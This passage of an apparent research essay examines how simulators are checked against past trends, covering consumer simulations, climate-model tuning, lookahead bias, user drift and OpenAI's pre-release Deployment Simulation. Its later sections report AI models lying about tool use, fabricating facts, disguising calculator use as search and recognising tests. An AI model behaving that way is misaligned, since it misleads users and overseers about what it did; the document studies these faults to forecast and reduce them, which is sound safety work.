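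In one case, 600 simulated consumers buy cars in Germany. The researchers adjusted the simulated market shares of 13 groups of brands using official registrations. The adjusted shares differ from those same registrations by an average of only 0.44 percentage points over 41 months, and the simulation closely follows the rise of the Chinese brand BYD. The researchers call the result a calibrated reconstruction and say that forecasting ability is a separate question. The close match would have no value as a hindcast check for choosing a simulator, because the shares were adjusted using the data they are compared with.

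In another case, a language model simulates the surveys behind consumer confidence indices. It answers each month's questions for 5,000 simulated households, which represent a population of 250,000. From January 2020 to March 2026, the simulated US index was off by an average of 3.45 points, less than any of 12 statistical forecasts. But each month's forecast also blended in the previous month's official value. In a separate US test, leaving out this blending raised the average error from 1.36 to 2.53 points.

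Last month's official value helps a simulator estimate this month's, but using it invalidates a test of whether the simulator can reproduce the trend. When the real index falls, the simulated one falls too because it is estimated from the falling official values. In a hindcast, a user simulator should receive the log of drivers and never the observed behaviour it is supposed to predict.

The strictest of these tests uses the Purchasing Managers' Index, a monthly survey of American manufacturers. Zhang and colleagues simulated 300 firms over the 32 months after the language model's training cutoff. The simulation's average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for the persistence baseline. They attribute this margin to the simulated survey, but such a small difference over 32 months could easily be chance. The simulation also predicted the direction of the monthly change correctly 58.6%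 of the time, compared with 51.7% for a consensus of market forecasts, a difference of about two correct predictions over the whole period.

An earlier study, which the platform reproduces, had a better result. It simulated how 1,000 Twitter users reacted to news during three American social movements, with language models playing the 300 most influential users and simple rules governing the rest. The researchers set the rules' parameters on one week of each movement and tested them on another. In all 15 comparisons, simulated average opinion followed the observed course more closely with the language models than with rules alone. The best versions had correlations of 0.61 to 0.76 with the observed course. These tests were out-of-sample in time and used real people's reactions to dated events, but each covered only a week.

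*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) provides a more detailed record of individual behaviour. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, contains everything that 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou did there between September and November 2025, including watching, searching, buying and complaining to customer service. Language models receive a person's profile and history and predict what that person does next. The best of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100, compared with 56.1 for three human annotators on a smaller sample of the tasks.

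Qwen3-235B needed a user's own history to do much better than guessing. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.67 with that history, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with another user's history. A simulated user based only on a short description may therefore miss most of what makes one person act differently from another.

The models made three systematic errors. Simulated users were too active, taking actions such as liking or buying far more often than real users, who did so in fewer than 10% of cases. They were too positive, and seldom expressed the strong irritation found in real complaints. They were also too similar to one another. The variation within one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the variation between people for real users, but 0.7 to 0.87 times for simulated users.

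Chen and colleagues also measured how much people's interests changed from one day to the next. Real users had a drift of 0.63 on a scale where 0 means the same set of interests and 1 means a completely different one. In LoCoMo, a dataset of invented long-term conversations, the drift was 0.17. The comparison is loose, because the real users were watching videos and the invented characters were writing to each other, but it suggests that invented users change too little.

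OmniBehavior is not a hindcast of a trend, because it covers only three months and the models are given the user's real earlier behaviour before each prediction, much as the confidence simulation was given last month's index. Its findings still matter for a hindcast. A constant excess of activity would do little harm, since a simulator that is 40 points too high both before and after a release gets the change right. But a simulated user who already likes nearly everything cannot show much of an increase.

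Excessive similarity among simulated users is harder to correct. A 10-point rise in some habit may mean that a tenth of users adopted it completely while the rest did not change. Nearly identical simulated users would tend to change together, by a little or all at once. They might match the average rise over one period but fail to match it over the next, when the remaining real users prove harder to win over. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half had explicitly checked whether the simulated people varied as much as real ones. Most that did check found too little variation. A hindcast should therefore compare how the change was distributed among users as well as its average, which requires records that follow individual people.

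## Can a simulator reproduce a past trend for the wrong reasons?

A climate model that overestimates greenhouse warming can still produce an accurate hindcast if it also overestimates aerosol cooling. The two errors cancel only while greenhouse gases and aerosols are both increasing. If greenhouse gases keep rising and aerosols do not, the model will forecast too much warming.

*Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) found signs of this in an older set of climate models. The models differed by a factor of two in their total human-caused *forcing*, the heat that greenhouse gases, aerosols and other human influences together add to the planet. The more sensitive models tended to have smaller forcing. Much of the difference in forcing came from aerosols, whose assumed effect varied threefold.

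Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, give an approximate formula that shows how the errors cancel. With the signs simplified, it is

T ≈ F ÷ (λ + εγ)

where T is the warming and F the change in forcing, in watts per square metre. λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, and εγ represents the heat that goes into the deep ocean. A sensitive model has a small λ. In their own model, which has an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of about 3°C, λ is 1.65 and εγ is 0.96. For an ECS of 7°C, they lower λ to 0.85 and find that aerosol cooling must rise from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts to keep the total warming similar.

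Suppose that greenhouse gases have added 3 watts so far and will add another 3, and that clean-air rules eventually remove the aerosols.

| | ECS about 3°C | ECS 7°C |
|---|---|---|
| Past forcing, after aerosol cooling | 2.35 watts | 1.5 watts |
| Past warming | 0.90°C | 0.83°C |
| Later forcing, without aerosols | 6 watts | 6 watts |
| Total warming by then | 2.3°C | 3.3°C |

The two models differ by less than a tenth of a degree in the past and by a full degree later.

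The timing of the warming can expose the problem. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, so Mauritsen and Roeckner's simulation of the 7°C case was colder than the real world from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Tokarska and colleagues name three CMIP6 models with a similar history, with little warming before 1980 and too much afterwards. But a model can match the timing and still contain offsetting errors. The geographical pattern of warming affects how much heat the planet loses, and a model in which this effect is stronger could have a high ECS and still warm at a realistic pace.

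### Tuning a model to the record

In 2013, Mauritsen and Roeckner's group at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology corrected programming errors in its atmosphere model and found that the model's equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) had doubled to about 7°C. Low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight, were disappearing too readily as the simulated climate warmed. The previous version had already warmed more than the real world, so the group decided to lower the ECS to about 3°C and discussed rejecting anything above 4°C.

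Fully measuring equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) takes weeks or months, so the modelers used a shortcut that ran overnight. They simulated ten years with normal sea temperatures and ten with the sea 4°C warmer, then compared the heat balance. The most effective change was to make small convective clouds mix more with the surrounding air. The final ECS was about 2.8°C, and the average of 100 runs closely followed the observed warming.

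This match is weak evidence that the model is good, because the group tuned the model to produce it. But they did so by adjusting the sensitivity, which also controls future warming. If they had strengthened the aerosol cooling instead, the model could have matched the total past warming and still forecast very high future warming.

Modelling centres differ in how much they use the record. In a survey of 23 centres that Mauritsen and Roeckner cite, 35% called twentieth-century warming an important target during development, and 30% did not consider it. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, reported that most groups do not tune precisely to the trend, but called for them to be clearer about what they do. Some centres may also have quietly discarded very sensitive models. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that the CMIP3 and CMIP5 ensembles contain fewer very sensitive models than chance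 variation in model-building would produce, though they cannot tell how common it is to discard them.

A tester does the same kind of tuning by rewriting a persona prompt until the simulated users correct the assistant as often as real users did.

### Can the same data tune a model and support it?

Many climate scientists believe that a model's match to data is not evidence for the model if the same data were used to tune it. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that this is far from obvious. For example, a model might be a straight line through some measurements, with an unknown slope and starting level. Each combination of slope and level is a separate hypothesis, and the measurements are more probable under some than under others. Picking the best combination is both tuning and ordinary testing of one hypothesis against another.

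They also argue that the data used to tune models can support one type of model over another. In an invented example, simulator type P has four settings, all equally plausible beforehand, under which the observed logs have probabilities of 2%, 4%, 40% and 2%, an average of 12%. Type Q also has four equally plausible settings, with probabilities of 1%, 1%, 8% and 2%, an average of 3%. A tester would use the logs to tune each type to its third setting, and the same logs would favour P over Q by four to one, the ratio of the averages.

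Suppose P had 40 settings, and one gave the logs a probability of 40% while the others gave them almost none. P's average would be only 1%, so the logs would be three times as probable under Q as under P, even though the best version of P fits them much better. The calculation therefore already penalises a model that can be made to fit almost anything.

One reply comes from Worrall, whom Steele and Werndl quote. He holds that data used to fill in the details of a theory support that version of it but not the general theory behind it. Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, replies with the weaker claim that, under conditions that climate models meet, a successful prediction is better evidence than a fit achieved while building the model. Such a prediction can reveal good features of a model that would be hard to detect in any other way.

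Steele and Werndl later argued in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016) that cross-validation, a standard statistical method, supports some aspects of the common view. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and scores it on the rest.

Frisch's argument seems the more useful one for user simulators, because testers with out-of-sample data need neither a list of possible settings nor a count of discarded prompts. The Bayesian calculation requires such a list and a judgement of how plausible each setting was beforehand. Nobody can write that list for a language model with billions of parameters and a free-form prompt, and few testers keep count of the prompts they discard.

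### Two simulators with the same hindcast

Even without offsetting errors, a simulator can match a past trend while attributing it to the wrong cause. In an invented example, experienced users of an assistant write long, detailed messages 40% of the time and newcomers 20% of the time. Over two years, the share of experienced users rises from 50% to 80%, so the overall share of long, detailed messages rises from 30% to 36%.

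Simulator A reproduces the observed rise in long messages by changing the mix of users. Simulator B keeps the mix at half and half, but all its users learn to write long messages more often. Both match the rise exactly. The assistant then launches in several new countries, and newcomers again make up half of its users.

| | Start | End, simulator A | End, simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of experienced users | 50% | 80% | 50% |
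| Long messages, experienced users | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| Long messages, newcomers | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Average | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| Forecast after the launch | – | 30% | 36% |

A hindcast of the average cannot separate the two, however long or precise the record, because the average combines two quantities:

rise = change in experienced share × gap between the groups + change within each group

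For A this is 0.3 × 20 + 0 = 6 points, and for B it is 0 + 6 = 6 points. (The formula assumes that both groups change by the same amount.)

Data on the two groups would distinguish simulator A from simulator B. Sign-up dates show how the mix changed. The tester can also compare newcomers at the start of the period with newcomers at the end. Simulator A implies 20% both times, while B implies a rise from 20% to 26%. With one message from each of about 400 newcomers at each date, a six-point difference would be about twice its standard error, so a company with its own logs could run this check with little effort. OpenAI's public figures are not detailed enough for this check.

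Following the same people over time could mislead the tester. If experience makes people write longer messages, a newcomer goes from 20% to 40% under simulator A too. The tester would see individuals improving and might wrongly conclude that B was right. To avoid this, the tester has to compare people with equal experience at different dates.

Learning and the changing mix of users may also both contribute to the rise. If the later newcomers wrote long messages 23% of the time, and experienced users had also gained three percentage points, each cause would explain about half of it.

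### When the model has read about the period

Wu and colleagues warn that a language model may already have read about the past events in a test. The warning also applies to tests that use past trends in AI assistant use, because reports on how people use ChatGPT and Claude are public, as are many of the conversations. Steele and Werndl argue more generally that evidence cannot count a second time if it has already shaped the starting probabilities.

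A language model can appear to forecast a rise in a share price when it is only repeating what was in its training data, a problem that researchers call *lookahead bias*. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that the training data often contain both a news story and later articles about the market's reaction, so a model can learn that a particular loan announcement came before a sharp rise. To detect this, the researchers give the model only a company and a date, without the news, and ask what it recalls. Any definite answer about the direction of the price must come from the training data. A tester could similarly ask a simulator, without any persona or conversation, how the share of work-related messages changed during 2025.

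Instructing the model to ignore everything after a certain date is an unreliable remedy. In *ExAnte* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet received such an instruction and still gave a share price from after the date, correct to the cent. With the simplest prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o leaked later information in 64 to 84% of share-price tests, depending on the company.

Newer models have the same problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models about 470 forecasting questions with known answers and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. It measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower is better. The models did better on questions from before the end of their training data than on later ones, and the instruction closed only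 48% of this gap.

To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that quarter, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have known about, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. The comparison involves only two models, but the result is hard to explain without leakage.

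Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show whether its forecast relied on knowledge of later events. An audit found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the written reasoning, yet the forecasts still benefited from knowledge of them. Models trained for reasoning referred to later events slightly less often but had a larger gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because the training data cover elections so heavily. It might therefore work fairly well for an obscure quantity, such as how often users correct an assistant, and less well for a widely reported trend, such as the growth of private use.

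### Using a later period

A tester can avoid most leakage by using only data from after the model's training cutoff, but developers' stated cutoffs are approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It first responded that it was unaware of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a good guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

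Paleka and colleagues recommend starting the test period a few months after the model's stated training cutoff, or using only data from after its release. A model contains no information from after its release unless the developer adds it later through the model's standing instructions. When testers compare several simulators, the test period has to start after their latest cutoff, so adding one new model can remove most of the usable record.

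A simulator that can search the web may also find later information. Search engines often have the wrong date for a page, and they rank old pages using current knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, they got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Hindsight can also bias the dated log of outside events that every simulator receives. Someone who writes the log today will tend to include the features that became popular and forget the ones that nobody used. Paleka and colleagues found a similar bias in forecasting questions generated from later news reports. On one such set, even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. A log copied from release notes written at the time would be safer.

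### Models that stop at a date

Another remedy is to train a model only on text published up to a certain date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduces ChronoGPT, a series of such models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds training to follow instructions and tests for leakage by asking who won presidential elections. The version with a 1999 cutoff correctly named Bill Clinton for 1992 but got all five later elections wrong. The researchers warn that documents with wrong publication dates could still let some later text in.

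Testers can also use these models to estimate how much leakage inflates a result. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared models whose training data excluded the test period with versions whose training data included it. For the DatedGPT model trained to follow instructions, including the test period raised a trading strategy's return from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or by about a sixth. A tester could likewise run a hindcast with two such versions of one model and treat the difference in fit as an estimate of the leakage.

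Date-limited models may also better represent the habits of a particular time. *NoLBERT* (2025) points out that "running a program" meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century, and that a model trained on both periods mixes the two meanings. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* notes that online text also over-represents recent years. A model trained on text up to 2026 may therefore write like a 2026 user even when its persona lives in 2023.

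The main drawback of date-limited models is their small size. The models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have up to 4 billion parameters and approach the language ability of two other small models, Gemma-3-4B and the 2023 LLaMA-7B. Even the larger UserLM-8b had trouble with the complicated instructions in τ-bench. A date-limited model could still be a reasonable base for a simulator trained on conversations up to the same date. But its hindcast would be evidence about that small simulator, and a tester would learn little from it about a much larger model.

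### Fixing the forecast in advance

Recording the forecast before anyone knows the outcome is the most reliable method, and Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard. It rules out leakage and tuning to the answer. For an AI assistant, the wait for the outcome might be three or six months.

The tester does not know which features, prices or rival products will appear. The tester can freeze the simulator, its prompts and the scoring rule now, then run the simulator later with a log of what happened. This tests how the simulated users respond to those events without also testing whether the tester can foresee them. The frozen model must not search the web or receive updates in the meantime.

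A simulator that reproduces one past trend could still have done so by luck. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who guesses the winner of an evenly balanced election and bases every other political forecast on that guess. The forecaster has a 50% chance of an excellent score. If testers register ten simulators and compare them on one period, the best may have scored highest because its builder happened to guess right about one large event.

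### Simulated users who change with the assistant

Even a simulator with no leakage and no tuning can give a misleading comparison between two assistants. In a real trial, a person's age, education and habits are the same whichever assistant they get. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that this is not true of a language model playing a user, because the model fills in whatever the persona leaves out using the whole conversation so far, including the assistant's messages. They call the result *user drift*.

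Their example is a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may go on to write him as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language about training, but as someone who rarely exercises if the coach speaks in general terms.

Suppose each coach satisfies 60% of athletes and 80% of other people. With the technical coach, the simulated man becomes an athlete in 70% of runs, so the satisfaction rate is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66%. With the general coach, he becomes an athlete in 30% of runs, and the rate is 74%. The general coach appears eight percentage points better, although the two are equally good.

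In symbols,

true effect = observed effect − selection bias

where the selection bias is the part of the difference that comes from comparing different people. It can make an effect look larger or smaller than it is.

The missing details of a simulated person are invisible, so Lin and colleagues look for drift with *negative controls*. These are questions whose answers should not depend on the assistant, such as the user's race or citizenship. They measure the difference between the answers with the *total variation distance*:

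TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer with assistant 1) − P(answer with assistant 2)|

The sum runs over all possible answers. A TVD of 0 means the answers have the same distribution with both assistants, and 1 means the two distributions do not overlap. In the coaches example, asking whether the man is a serious athlete would give a TVD of 0.4.

Six language models played users whose personas specified only age and sex. In one experiment, the simulated person read a statement for or against making border security a priority and then answered a survey question about illegal immigration. In two others, the person asked an AI agent to recommend a book or a film. The agent had instructions to discuss a particular title either favourably or unfavourably, and the person then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Most models played 100 personas 30 times each with both versions of the statement or instructions,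 while Gemini 3 Flash played 10 personas five times.

In most cases, the answers to the negative controls differed substantially between the two versions. In the film experiment, the two oldest and smallest models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, drifted very little. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring what kind of person fits a conversation. If so, replacing a simulator with a more capable model could make the problem worse. But Gemma-3-4B drifted the most in the survey, so the evidence that stronger models drift more is mixed.

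Some of the measured distance is noise. Lin and colleagues note that TVD is above zero in small samples even without drift. For a question with two equally likely answers, 30 trials per version give an average TVD of about 0.10 by chance, and five trials give about 0.25. The Gemini results are therefore especially hard to interpret. Some of the controls are also imperfect, though race and citizenship are cleaner tests. A real person who has just read a statement about border security might answer other political questions differently, and an agent's description of a book might affect whether someone claims to have heard of it.

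To reduce drift, the researchers fill in more of the persona before the comparison.

1. Run the simulated user with both versions of the assistant, and afterwards ask about something the persona left open, such as religion or favourite genre.
2. Pick one of the answers at random from all the runs with both versions.
3. Add that answer to the persona, so that it is now the same for both versions.
4. Start again with fresh conversations, and repeat until the TVD is low enough.

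The researchers added up to 26 details about each simulated person, two at a time. The first six were demographic, and the other 20 were specific to the experiment, such as how the person chooses films. In the survey, drift eventually fell, but for several models it first rose when the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. Details related to the subject were better at reducing drift. In the book and film experiments, drift fell clearly for many of the models but hardly at all for GPT-OSS-20B. The measured effect of the assistant's attitude also changed over the first few rounds of added details and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimate.

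The lower TVD may exaggerate the improvement, because a more detailed persona makes many answers nearly certain, which reduces chance differences as well as drift. Each fixed detail can also narrow the simulated population or shift it away from the real one, so Lin and colleagues recommend adding as few as possible. They do not claim the method removes all bias.

In a hindcast, drift could create a trend that looks like learning. The tester runs the same personas with last year's assistant and this year's. If the new assistant writes more technically, the simulated users may behave more like experienced people and write longer messages, by about the observed amount. Simulator B in the earlier example would then match the record because its newcomers had drifted into different personas. A tester can check for this by asking the simulated users after each conversation how long they have been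 using AI assistants. Their answers should be the same in both runs because the personas are the same.

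## Has a simulated deployment been checked against what followed release?

OpenAI has done this for three releases of the reasoning models in ChatGPT. Its method, which Williams and colleagues call Deployment Simulation, replays real conversations and so tests the assistant rather than a simulated user population. It still provides a rare record of forecasts from a simulation next to what real users later got. The steps are:

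1. Cut off conversations with the current model after a randomly chosen user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
2. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of faults to track.
3. Fix the grading instructions for each fault, and have another model grade the replies. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast.
4. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

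The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 faults, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts. The researchers left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat.

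Using real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to detect. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### Which forecasts were blind

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, when the real rates already existed. Leakage is a smaller worry here than with simulated forecasters, because the model only answers users and makes no predictions.

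For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had made the simulation look better. One had weakened a rival forecasting method, and the other was a typing error that put the old rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The results below use the corrected figures.

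### Predicting the direction of change

The rival method, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 system card that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use. The rates might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the old one.

Nine of the harmful-content faults have forecasts from both methods. The table counts the cases in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

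| Release | Large changes | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, retrospective | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, retrospective | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, blind | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 7 |

The simulation's often-quoted score of 12 out of 13 (92%) therefore includes only four blind forecasts. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the method could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

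### Comparison with the persistence baseline

Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates from the three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

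A correlation between forecast and observed rates across different faults mostly reflects how common each fault is. Suppose three faults occur 1, 10 and 100 times per 100,000 replies, and a new model doubles all three rates. A forecast of no change would miss every increase but still have a correlation of 1 with the observed rates on a log scale.

The rates of real faults vary nearly as widely. With GPT-5.4, they ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 for remarks about being tested to 322 per 100,000 for fabricated facts. The published rates allow a direct comparison with the persistence baseline, which here is the rate measured with GPT-5.2.

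| GPT-5.4, all 20 faults | Simulation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real rates, log scale | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median error | 1.47 times | 1.53 times |
| Faults forecast more accurately | 11 | 9 |

Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test of whether the simulation would beat persistence. For each fault, the score was

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of faulty replies among N real ones. A lower score is better. Averaged over the 20 faults, the simulation scored slightly worse than persistence, and the test gave no support for the claim that it was better (p = 0.66).

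The simulation and the old rates were nearly tied as forecasts, and a few common faults decided which did better. For lying about tools, the simulation forecast a rate of 198 per 100,000, close to the real rate of 207, which was up from 65. For fabricated facts, it forecast 127 when the real rate was 322, so the old rate of 268 would have been much closer.

The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, which is 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on this forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

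The correlation between forecast and real changes is a fairer measure of what the simulation adds. On a log scale, it is 0.39 for all 20 faults and 0.73 without calculator hacking. Both figures are probably too high, because forecast and real changes are measured from the same earlier rate, so noise in that rate pushes both in the same direction. Still, the simulation seems to contain real information about how rates change.

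OpenAI stresses that the simulation beat persistence, a forecast of no change, for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It beat persistence for only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but a forecast of no change must do badly on them. Before the release, nobody knows which faults will change that much.

### Did earlier accuracy carry over?

The three releases also allow a small hindcast check of the assistant. The table gives the typical error (the geometric mean), calculated from the published rates, for the nine harmful-content faults.

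| Release | Simulation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.43 times | 2.37 times |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.11 times | 1.49 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.48 times | 1.64 times |

The better method changed with each release, so a developer who picked the one that had done better at the previous release would have picked the worse one twice.

The developer could also use past errors to correct the next forecast. This would have worked well for harassment, where the real rate was 1.8 times the forecast for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 times for GPT-5.2. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by a similar factor gives 68, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But most of the other errors were less stable. For help with violent crime, the real rate was four times the forecast for GPT-5.2 but matched it exactly for GPT-5.4. Correcting all nine forecasts would have raised the typical error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of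 1.48 to 1.62.

The data cover only nine faults and three releases, and some of the rates depend on a handful of conversations. The team may also have changed the simulation between releases. Even so, this is the closest thing to a real test of whether past accuracy helps a developer choose or correct such a forecast, and the results give no reason to think it does.

### Where the errors came from

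A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example in how its tools work. It can also be wrong because people start having different conversations. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. The error then splits into two factors:

real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ second simulated rate) × (second simulated rate ÷ forecast)

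The first factor measures the effect of the environment, because both sides use the same model and the same source of conversations. The second measures the effect of the shift in conversations, because only the conversations differ. These effects can partly cancel. If the environment lowers a forecast by a factor of three and older conversations raise it by a factor of two, the forecast ends up too low by a factor of only 1.5.

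The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed.

This matters for user simulation because the second factor includes changes in what people ask and how they have adapted to the new model. For GPT-5.4, forecasting those changes perfectly would have reduced the worst errors less than copying the live service more closely. But this result comes from one fairly modest upgrade, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming it would hold for a model with very different abilities.

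Using more recent conversations might reduce the second factor. The conversations used for the GPT-5.4 forecast ended on January 31, nearly six weeks before the researchers began measuring the real rates.

Tools are harder to simulate when the assistant is an agent that edits files and runs programs, because an unreleased model shouldn't do this on live systems. For a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had a language model invent the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it was at the time and examples of past responses. Another model, shown a real and a simulated continuation, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without this help. That comparison measures only resemblance, but the researchers also report, as evidence of accuracy, that GPT-5.4's simulated fault rates were close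 to its real ones in the same setting. They made forecasts for GPT-5.5 too, but the paper does not compare those with later outcomes.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the main study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent logs. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models had the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

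Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models. For each fault, they ranked the models once by real rates and once by WildChat rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where chance would give about zero. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across faults, because it doesn't depend on some faults being more common than others. Conversations two or three years old can evidently still help compare new assistants.

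They are much less useful for agents. For six faults that mostly concern tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few such tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, and compared the result with a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs among the 11 models they shared, even though one method replays ordinary users' conversations and the other invents difficult users. But this shows only that two tests agree, because the comparison included no data on real use of the other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up.

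### What a single reply leaves out

The simulation keeps the real user's words fixed, so it never generates a user's reaction. Its successes are therefore no evidence that an invented population would behave like real people, or that simulated users would adapt to a new assistant as real users do.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no details. This may be because the graders judge only the last reply and many of the recorded conversations already contain several turns. Longer simulations might matter more for faults that build up gradually, such as encouraging a user to depend on the assistant. The forecast rate for that fault was 10.6 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 32.1.

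OpenAI says that its experiments also could not measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The company treats the method as a complement to deliberately difficult tests, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists it as one of several current methods.

### Tuning a simulator to match real robots

Robotics researchers can run the same program in a simulator and on a real robot, so they can easily measure how well the simulator predicts real performance. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation programs on a real robot in a room with cardboard obstacles, and in simulation, using a 3D scan of that room. They calculated the correlation between the programs' simulated and real success rates.

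It was only 0.18. Nearly all the programs did very well in the simulator, partly because a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the programs had learned to use this to cut corners. The real robot stopped when it touched something.

Kadian and colleagues tried the simulator with sliding on and off, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. They kept the settings that gave the highest correlation, which were no sliding and no random error. The correlation rose to 0.844. For a second score, which also rewards short routes, it rose from 0.60 to 0.875, and the number of program pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

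Real robots do make random errors, so the most predictive setting was less realistic in one respect. Kadian and colleagues suspect that they modeled these errors poorly.

They chose the settings using the same runs that produced the final correlation, so 0.844 is not an out-of-sample result. They had an independent reason to turn off sliding, since real robots do not slide, but the only reason to remove the random errors was that doing so improved the correlation.

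The programs also ran in simulations of other buildings, so the published scores allow a rough check of whether the tuned settings work elsewhere. On the score that rewards short routes, results in those simulations correlated with the real robot's results at 0.74 under the original settings, but only 0.24 under the tuned ones. This is not a proper test, because the robot never drove through the real buildings, and nine programs is a small sample. But it suggests settings tuned to one room may not give a better ranking elsewhere. A tester who adjusts simulated users until they rank a few assistants correctly would face the same risk with the next assistant.

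Results from newer robotics simulators can correlate strongly with real results on some tasks. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated results for picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real attempts. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but much less certain, because there were fewer real attempts.

### Choosing a forecasting method in simulation

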